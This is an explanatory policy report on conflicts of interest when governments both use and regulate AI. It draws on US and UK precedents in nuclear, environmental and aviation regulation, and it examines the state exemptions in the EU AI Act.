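# Conflicts of interest when states both use and regulate advanced AI

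## What does it mean for a state to both use AI and regulate it?

Governments write and enforce rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but also buy it and use it for war, intelligence, policing and paying benefits. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks, has both roles. Since June 2026 its director has been responsible for deciding which new AI models are capable enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny before release, and in August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

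It is not inherently improper for a state to both use AI and regulate it. A government that never used AI would have to judge it without first-hand experience, and some of the dangers are visible only to states. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues for federal oversight partly because the federal government has classified intelligence that no company can match. But a model's ability to find software flaws is a reason both to restrict its release and for a state to want it, so whoever decides how much scrutiny the model needs may have something to gain from the decision.

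### The roles a state can hold

"Using" and "regulating" AI each cover several roles. A state is a user when its staff run AI in their work, and a buyer when it pays for the system and negotiates the terms. The office that signs the contract is often separate from the people who use the product, and the contract can cover much more than a purchase. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) examines more than 400 pages of records on deals that the US defense department made with four AI companies in 2025. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions, which makes the military closer to a co-developer than a customer.

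A state can also be a funder or part-owner. Singapore has committed S$270 million to its national supercomputing centre and related training. The US government has taken a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, and holdings in mining and quantum computing firms, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A few weeks later, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Supporters of public ownership want citizens to share in the profits of AI, but a government with shares in a developer loses money when its own safety officials delay a product.

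The remaining roles are what people usually mean by regulation. A rule-maker sets duties. A tester examines models or systems to find out what they can do and how they fail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing office, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, both do this. An enforcer investigates breaches and imposes consequences.

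A state's roles as user and regulator of AI overlap. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that procurement rules can make the state's expectations a condition of selling to it, which lets the state set rules as a buyer without a new statute. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, tried this in 2026 with draft contract terms requiring language models to follow "unbiased AI principles". The privacy group EPIC and three other organisations asked it to drop the requirement as ill-defined, according to EPIC's *Government AI Use* page.

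### Conflict of interest, role conflict and capture

A conflict of interest exists when a person or body with a duty to judge on behalf of others also stands to gain or lose from the judgment. The term describes their position and doesn't imply misconduct, so a meat inspector who owns shares in the slaughterhouse she inspects has a conflict of interest even if she has never approved bad meat.

Role conflict is a related institutional problem in which one body or government holds two duties that favor different decisions. Nobody has to profit, and both duties can be legitimate. For example, Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. A military planner has a fair reason to want that, since a chatbot built for the public may refuse any question about explosives.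 But a safety tester counts the refusal of dangerous requests as a safeguard, so a government that employs both has conflicting goals for the model's refusal rate.

Regulatory capture differs from role conflict in that the pressure on the regulator comes from outside the government. The regulated industry gains influence over its regulator by lobbying, by offering officials their next job, or simply by being the only party that understands the product. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a single AI regulator would also attract other powerful interest groups, including licensed professions that might lobby for a rule requiring one of their members to review any AI output that competes with their work. In role conflict the pressure starts inside the government, so the usual defences against capture (lobbying registers, waiting periods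 before officials join industry) do not address it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of India's data protection law that "The regulator regulates its own appetite". Its argument is economic. A state agency benefits from collecting more records, while the people described in them bear most of the harm. An independent regulator would stop the collection once the additional harm to society exceeded the additional benefit. A regulator that answers to the same executive as the agency has no incentive of its own to stop it, so collection continues past that point. This is a prediction from incentives, and no one has measured the excess collection. It also leaves out other checks on the state, such as courts, legislatures and the press. But it does identify something to look for, which is whether the body that could refuse the collection would lose anything by approving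 it.

Role conflict and capture can reinforce each other. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, observes in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers and Chips* that governments with national AI champions want those firms to grow but must also impose export controls or safety limits on them. A company lobbying such a government already has allies among the officials who want it to grow.

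### One state, many bodies

"The state" is shorthand that can mislead. In April 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger government systems (Curry, 2026, *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*). By early May, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's finding, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In August, a federal judge held the finding illegal. It is hard to identify a single "interest of the state" in these events.

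The severity of the conflict depends on what the user of AI and its overseer share. The conflict is sharpest when one official both uses AI and regulates it. It is nearly as sharp when two agencies answer to the same minister, who can settle their disputes in private and may care more about one agency's mission. Separate ministries have their own budgets and some institutional pride, but they still answer to the same head of government. In the United States, for example, the White House ordered a system for reviewing powerful models on June 2, 2026. Three days later, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes, it issued a memorandum on AI in national security, in which it told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An overseer is more independent when it has its own statute, protected funding and a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, or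 when it belongs to another level of government, as the European Commission does in relation to a member state's police.

A tester within the chain of command can see classified uses that an outsider cannot, and can get faults fixed quickly. But it cannot easily report findings that would embarrass its superiors.

### How much AI governments use

The United States publishes one of the more detailed public counts of government AI use. Civilian agencies must list their AI uses each year for the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the 2025 list, which OMB completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Estimates of the increase depend on the starting figure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which fits the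 2024 total of 2,133 cited in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Part of the increase, by either measure, comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had begun reporting research projects and that its actual use had not changed much.

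The US federal government's 3,611 listed AI use cases range from translation tools to a system the Bureau of Prisons is developing to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct", an example highlighted in Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 are in operation or on trial. The Justice Department lists 170 uses that support law enforcement and the Department of Homeland Security lists 86, while 17 of the Social Security Administration's entries support services and benefits processing.

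Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which brings extra duties such as testing before deployment. The label applies when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious effects, and the agency that wants to use the system decides whether it meets that test. Agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the list, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires. The public list doesn't show whether safeguards are missing or only paperwork.

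Office chatbots have spread faster than these specialised systems. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Still, *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the federal government is falling behind the private sector and that civilian agencies are especially slow, so part of this growth is catching up.

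None of these figures includes the military, for which the best public numbers are contracts and headcounts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each, according to CDAO (2025). The combined ceiling is $800 million, but actual payments may be far lower. By September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department has also opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models that it planned for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in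 Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### Three kinds of state exemption

The count leaves out the military because of a state exemption, a legal provision that frees government bodies or their purposes from some or all of a law's duties. There are three kinds of state exemption, and the rules for the US inventory contain all of them.

An exemption by purpose applies to a use of AI regardless of which agency is responsible for it. Even civilian agencies, for example, need not list their national security uses. This is reasonable, because a public list of what an intelligence operation relies on would help its targets. The weakness is that the agency seeking the exemption usually decides whether its purpose qualifies, and outsiders cannot check that decision because they never hear about it.

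An exemption by type of body covers everything an institution does with AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), for example, exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies entirely. Such an exemption is simple to apply and leaves little room for argument about what it covers, but it doesn't separate routine uses from sensitive ones. Pentagon staff use ChatGPT to fill in travel forms, and the exemption covers that use as fully as it covers targeting.

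An exemption by duty leaves a public body subject to the law but lifts particular obligations. Under the same guidance, agencies need not describe each use of ordinary commercial software unless it is high-impact; they only certify that such uses exist. OMB justifies this as practical because so many office products now have AI built in. Elsewhere, a law may exempt public bodies from fines, on the argument that fining a ministry only moves taxpayers' money between government accounts, or it may let police record a system in a register that the public cannot see. Although these exemptions are formally the mildest, they can make a law much less effective even if every other duty remains, because outsiders depend on public registers to learn of breaches and on fines to penalize them.

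A person can have no recourse even where no exemption applies. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found that an agency can have a duty without residents having any right they can invoke. The agency may meet all its internal obligations while the person affected never learns that AI was involved.

### What frontier safety oversight consists of

Frontier safety oversight concerns AI models themselves, whereas most of the rules described so far concern particular uses of AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the oversight consists of testing, reporting and enforcement meant to prevent them from causing severe harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

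The US order of June 2, Executive Order 14409, shows how a state can test AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and it works with officials to choose those partners. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The US also has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the government has very little to enforce when it tests a model.

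The European Union has more of the other two parts. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Commission, its AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that how well this works depends on the capacity of those institutions and on technical standards that are still incomplete.

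On paper, state exemptions cover what a government does with AI, while frontier duties fall on the company that develops the model. An army's exemption from a public register does not release its supplier from safety testing. In practice, the two overlap when a model is adapted for government use. The Pentagon has begun to deploy versions of frontier models tuned for military work, and a tester who has examined only the public version cannot assume that a version tuned to refuse less will behave the same way.

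## Do governments enforce rules against themselves?

Governments do enforce rules against themselves, but probably less reliably than against companies, and some of the worst failures came in programmes that their leaders considered urgent. Pollution and safety rules offer much more evidence on this than AI does, because governments have applied them to their own power plants, hospitals, weapons factories and aircraft for decades. Most of this evidence is American.

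### One agency against another

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, and Patricia Rachal asked in their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?* (now hosted by National Affairs) whether an agency can succeed when its goal requires another agency to behave differently. They were pessimistic, even about agencies that are efficient and responsive.

*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) identifies four obstacles to one government agency regulating another. First, the regulator usually cannot cut off the other agency's money. The federal government can threaten to withhold public health insurance payments from a private hospital, but this threat doesn't work on veterans' hospitals because Congress funds them directly. Second, public agencies have competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had a worse environmental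 record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap electricity, and cleaner plants would have raised the price. Third, the regulator has no control over the other agency's budget, staff or structure, whereas it can end a private company's contract or take the company to court. Fourth, each agency can find allies elsewhere in government to help it resist.

Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who want more regulation might therefore have to leave more services in private hands.

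Koppell objects that all their examples are public bodies, so they can't rule out that private companies are just as hard to regulate. Officials can rarely carry out a threat to withhold payments from a hospital, and regulators of private firms also have to balance competing goals. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had to promote the airlines while policing their safety. Koppell's own pilot study, which coded a small number of published cases, found no dramatic difference between public and private regulation, though the culture of the relationship and the role of the courts did seem to differ.

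### Public and private polluters compared

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, made the comparison that Wilson and Rachal had not. They used US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records on facilities that do the same job under public and private owners. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18% government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed the 4,277 water utilities (89% public) that served at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They estimated how much difference public ownership made, after adjusting for state, year, past violations, local poverty and other characteristics.

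| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | about 9% more likely | yes |
| "High-priority violator" of clean air rules | about 20% more likely | yes |
| Health violations, drinking water | 14% more | yes |
| Monitoring violations, drinking water | 29% more | yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air breach | about 1% less likely | no |
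| Fine after a clean air breach | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | about 3 percentage points less likely | no |

A high-priority violator is a facility that fails, often persistently, to meet core duties such as pollution limits. Monitoring violations are procedural lapses such as skipped water samples or late reports. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations may be a better test of management than health violations, which can depend on how dirty a utility's source water was.

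The gaps are modest in absolute terms. Public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely to break clean air rules in a given year, and public water utilities committed roughly one extra health violation a year for every fifty utilities. The evidence on penalties is weaker than the evidence on violations, because only the result for clean air fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the drinking water result as support because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. But even in complete data, chance affects which facilities break rules and which get caught, so a difference that chance could easily produce is weak evidence.

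The findings on violations also have limits. When Konisky and Teodoro extended their clean air analysis to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Their drinking water results also conflict with earlier research. In *Regulating Government*, Davies and Probst (2001) found that public bodies did worse than private ones under the Clean Water Act, which covers pollution of rivers and lakes, but apparently better under the Safe Drinking Water Act. However, they warned that their data were poor, and Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for more differences between utilities, so the later study probably deserves more weight.

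These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of lenient regulators from other causes. A public hospital that treats patients nobody else will take may break more rules because it is short of money, even if its regulator is strict. Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

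The data also provide little evidence about how one national department polices another. Only 137 of the 4,329 government-run facilities were federal. Most belonged to towns, cities and other local bodies, so Konisky and Teodoro mainly measured how federal and state regulators treat local government.

### Why penalties lose their force

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that public ownership changes two calculations, the facility's and the regulator's. A facility obeys a rule when it expects obeying to cost less than breaking it. A regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would do the regulator more harm than punishing it, taking into account the risk that a court or legislature overturns the penalty.

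When a regulator fines a company, the owners lose money and have a reason to change its practices. A company that keeps breaking the rules may go out of business and lose its customers to a competitor. A fine on a public agency mostly moves public money between accounts. It may embarrass the agency's managers, but it doesn't reduce anyone's profits. The agency is no worse off financially if the legislature makes up the loss, and otherwise the people who depend on it may get worse service. Regulators can also rarely make a credible threat to close an agency. The EPA, for example, could not realistically shut down the US Navy.

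Legislators can also block the payment. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to a military spending bill that stopped the Pentagon from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress. President Clinton said he was "troubled" by the clause but signed the bill and told the Pentagon to request approval immediately whenever it incurred a penalty.

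Punishing an agency is politically harder for a regulator than punishing a private company, because agencies have allies in the legislature. After the TVA lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court over its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam. Regulators may also sympathise with fellow officials. In several of Davies and Probst's interviews, federal officials referred to another agency as "we" or "us".

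When one federal department breaks rules that another enforces, the president, who oversees both, could in theory order it to comply. But overruling a department hurts the president politically, so the White House gives such orders sparingly, and departments can often resist them.

A regulator could try to get around a shared superior by going to court. In 1949 the US Supreme Court allowed the United States to sue the Interstate Commerce Commission, one of its own agencies, and later courts agreed that two agencies can have a genuine legal dispute. But the Justice Department represents nearly all federal agencies, and Davies and Probst report that from the Reagan administration onward it refused to let one sue another, on the theory that the president alone should settle disputes within the executive branch. In principle this also helps the regulator, because an agency that receives an EPA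 order cannot challenge it in court. Some officials nevertheless described the EPA as "toothless" without the power to sue.

States and citizens can enforce some rules against federal agencies, but sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue a government without its consent, limits them. The main US environmental laws give that consent only for limited purposes. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations of water and hazardous waste law. Legislators can remove this immunity when they want to, as Congress did for hazardous waste later that year.

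### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had a sharper conflict, because the same five commissioners were responsible for both promotion and safety. Congress created the commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 it told the commission to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The Cold War made promotion urgent. Commissioner Thomas Murray had already warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union.

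According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced design that produces new fuel as it runs, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved a construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting. They refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and would give it to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC only if the committee kept it confidential.

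The commissioners could argue that the permit only let the company build the reactor, and that the company still had to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating licence. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the AEC's successor, do not portray the commission as careless, because its staff based their rules on the best science they had. But officials saw the industry's growth as the more immediate need, and they found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors.

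Senator Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee, asked its staff whether separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. They advised against a split, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. In 1957 Congress instead required public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the safety panel's reports.

These reforms did not remove the conflict. In the 1960s the AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactors to developing breeder reactors. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped without reaching a simulated reactor core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. Even so, the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and withheld it from the oversight committee. At the time,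 the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme.

By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters stood to gain from the separation because distrust of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was increasing opposition to new plants. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the act divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research and development agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

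The split did not extend to nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy inherited the weapons plants and kept overseeing their nuclear safety itself. An EPA official told Davies and Probst that, 10 or 15 years before their 2001 report, the energy and defense departments had "routinely refused" to accept that hazardous waste law applied to them. By then contamination at the former weapons sites was the country's worst hazardous waste problem in risk, scale and cost. A federal group estimated in 1995 that cleaning up the Department of Energy's sites would cost $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years. Some of the contamination dates from the 1940s and 1950s, before modern waste law existed, so self-regulation is only part of the explanation. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations.

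### The Military Aviation Authority

Britain tried to solve a similar problem while leaving regulation inside the ministry that used the equipment. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe, a hazard that had been part of the design for decades. A formal safety assessment should have caught it a few years before the crash, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft had both assumed that a plane with some 30 years of service must be safe.

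Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's priorities. Years of cuts and reorganisation had shifted managers' attention from airworthiness to budgets, and responsibility for safety was spread so widely that nobody clearly held it. He recommended a separate airworthiness regulator, and the ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010.

The authority writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the units that fly them. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and many of its staff are serving officers, so they can inspect secret equipment and understand how crews use it. However, they don't command squadrons or buy aircraft, so a failed inspection doesn't delay a project of their own. The rules also make named senior officers personally responsible for the safety of flying under their command. This partly addresses the weakness of fines, which don't hurt a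 ministry's budget the way a safety failure can hurt an officer's career.

The AEC had a regulatory staff too, but it reported to commissioners who were also trying to build an industry. In 1956 the staff recommended the permit that the outside experts had questioned. A separate unit inside an agency therefore gives little protection if its decisions go to people who must both promote and regulate the industry. The Military Aviation Authority only reduces this problem, because the defence secretary is still responsible for both the regulator and the air force. Crown immunity also protects the ministry from prosecution under health and safety law, so Britain's civilian safety regulator can only formally censure it. The Military Aviation Authority's effect on safety is hard to measure because fatal crashes are rare and the fleet has changed.

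### What carries over to AI

The financial and legal obstacles largely apply to AI too. A fine on a police force for misusing facial recognition comes out of public money, just like a fine for polluting a river. This helps explain why the EU's AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent public bodies can be fined. In the United States, if the Justice Department maintains its position, the Commerce Department's AI testers could not sue the Pentagon over an unsafe model.

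The AEC's history is the closest parallel for frontier models. Its officials thought they were in a race with a rival power, and they had to judge a new technology before anyone had agreed on standards for it. Under those conditions, an official can favour the mission without breaking any rule, by being optimistic about open questions. American officials who test frontier models in 2026 face similar pressure, because the White House wants defence and intelligence staff to have those models quickly. The worry about recruitment has also returned, because many of the people who know enough to test a frontier model work for its developer or for the agencies that want to use it.

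Rules are easier to enforce in frontier AI than they were in nuclear technology because a few private companies build the models, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission began as the owner of nearly all the country's nuclear technology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the small number of companies makes them easier for the law to reach. A government can fine or sue them even if it struggles to discipline its own departments. But if it depends on one of them for military work, punishing that company could disrupt the government's own operations.

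Other differences make enforcement harder. The Military Aviation Authority can certify a type of aircraft that will change slowly over decades, but AI developers update their models almost weekly, so a test result can soon be out of date. Violations are also harder to see. Konisky and Teodoro's theory assumes that the regulator knows who has broken the rules, which is a reasonable simplification for power plants and water utilities, where inspectors can take samples. But when an intelligence agency uses a model to choose whom to watch, the people it watches do not know, and an outside regulator may not know that the system exists.

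## What does European law exempt?

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Police and border agencies have to follow the Act, but they get exceptions to several of its bans and to many of its rules on informing the public. Other public bodies, such as benefits offices, get few exemptions. They also have some duties that most companies don't, including assessing how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it.

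The Act became law in 2024 and is taking effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its main duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to the military exclusion or the exceptions for live facial recognition.

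### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor that runs a system for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. It also covers systems that run outside the EU, if people in the EU use the results only for these purposes.

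Recital 24 of the Council of the EU's text of the Act covers systems that have more than one purpose. Recitals are explanatory notes that guide courts but create no duties of their own. If an army lends its system to the police, the police must make sure that it complies with the Act. If a company sells one system to both an intelligence service and a police force, the company must comply, but the intelligence service's use is still exempt. An army's use of a product designed for civilians is also exempt.

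The word "exclusively" therefore restricts suppliers more than it restricts governments. A supplier loses the exemption once it sells the same system for any other purpose, but an intelligence service keeps its exemption whatever it buys.

Article 2(3) doesn't define national security or set out a procedure for claiming the exemption. A state that relies on it doesn't have to notify a regulator or record its reasons. By contrast, a supplier that considers its system too harmless to count as high-risk, even though it works in a high-risk field such as policing, must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

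Article 2(4) adds a narrower exemption for foreign authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police or courts, as long as their country adequately protects people's rights. European authorities that use the results must still comply with EU law.

### A model built only for a defence ministry

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, the finished tools that people use. It doesn't mention the general-purpose models that developers build those tools on. Two nearby exemptions, for scientific research and for development before release, cover both "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the military exclusion doesn't exempt a general-purpose model, even one that a company builds only for a defence ministry.

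The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model for its own use probably doesn't do that, but a company that sells one to a ministry probably does. The company would have to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company would then also have to notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. The Commission would normally add the model to a public list.

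A government could reply that exempting a targeting system makes little sense if its supplier must still publish a summary of the training data. It could also cite the first sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security and isn't limited to systems. That argument is stronger for an intelligence agency's model than for an army's logistics model, because the sentence mentions national security but not defence. On balance, the text favours applying the duties to a model that a company sells for ordinary defence work, but only a court could settle the point.

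### Exceptions for police and border agencies

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition, which matches passers-by against a database as cameras film them, in publicly accessible places. Police may still use it where strictly necessary for three purposes: to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

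These exceptions apply in a country only if it passes a law adopting them, and it can keep a complete ban instead. Where they apply, police must assess the effects on people's rights, register the system, and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are looking for. In an emergency they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected. They must also report each use to the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

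Several other bans in Article 5 leave room for the police:

- The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.
- The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it doesn't reach police interviews or border checks.
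- The ban on using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or politics has an exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether this frees police from the ban or only lets them sort images that they lawfully hold.
- A ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. The European Union's lawmakers made an exception for authorities that national law permits to generate such material for investigations.

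The Act regulates searches of recorded footage less strictly than live recognition. Police looking for a suspect must get permission beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. They may never search footage in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

Police can also start using some systems before anyone has checked them. High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, which establishes that they meet the Act's requirements. In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police can put a system into service and ask the market surveillance authority for permission during or after its use. The same authority assesses biometric systems that need an outside assessment if the customer is a police or immigration agency. This keeps sensitive details away from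 commercial testing firms, but the authority will later have to enforce the rules on a system that it approved.

Most public bodies must record their use of high-risk systems in a public EU database. Under Article 49(4), police, migration, asylum and border agencies instead use a secure section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. Their entries are also shorter and omit the summary of the rights assessment. Journalists and defence lawyers therefore cannot use the database to find out which police force uses which system.

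Article 50 requires developers and users of AI to tell people when they are talking to a machine, when a system is reading their emotions and when a video is a deepfake. These duties do not apply where the law authorises the use of the AI to detect or investigate crimes. An undercover officer could therefore use a chatbot that poses as a person. The exceptions for chatbots and emotion recognition require safeguards for other people's rights, but the exception for deepfakes does not.

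Even in their reports to regulators, police can leave out "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Regulators therefore depend partly on the police's own judgment about what is safe to disclose.

### Fines and deadlines

A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a country could set no fine for a police force that uses live facial recognition unlawfully. The country would still need an effective penalty, and the Act allows warnings and other non-monetary measures.

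The omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems in fields such as policing, migration and public benefits from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The other dates in this table come from the current version of the Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Provision | What it gives the state | Date |
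|---|---|---|
| Article 2(3) | exclusion of military, defence and national security systems | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 5 | exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 99(8) | national choice on fining public bodies | August 2, 2025 |
| Article 50 | no duty to inform the public when AI detects or investigates crime | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 49(4) | registration out of public view | August 2, 2026 (little effect before December 2, 2027) |
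| Article 111(2) | extra time for existing high-risk systems | compliance by August 2, 2030 |

The non-public register will have little to record before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Police can already use live facial recognition under the exceptions where national law allows, but the article that sets out what their rights assessment must contain also doesn't apply in its own right until December 2027.

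The Act gives public bodies more time for old high-risk systems than for new ones, but it eventually treats them more strictly than companies. If a private company's high-risk system is already on the market in December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes it. Until then, a police force can keep buying new copies of an old system, because the extra time covers every unit of a model that was on the market before the December 2027 cut-off.

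### Data protection law and the Council of Europe convention

A system exempt from the AI Act may still have to comply with EU data protection law, which the Act doesn't replace. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police, prosecutors and other authorities when they handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws. A police force follows the directive when it searches for a suspect and the GDPR when it manages its own staff records.

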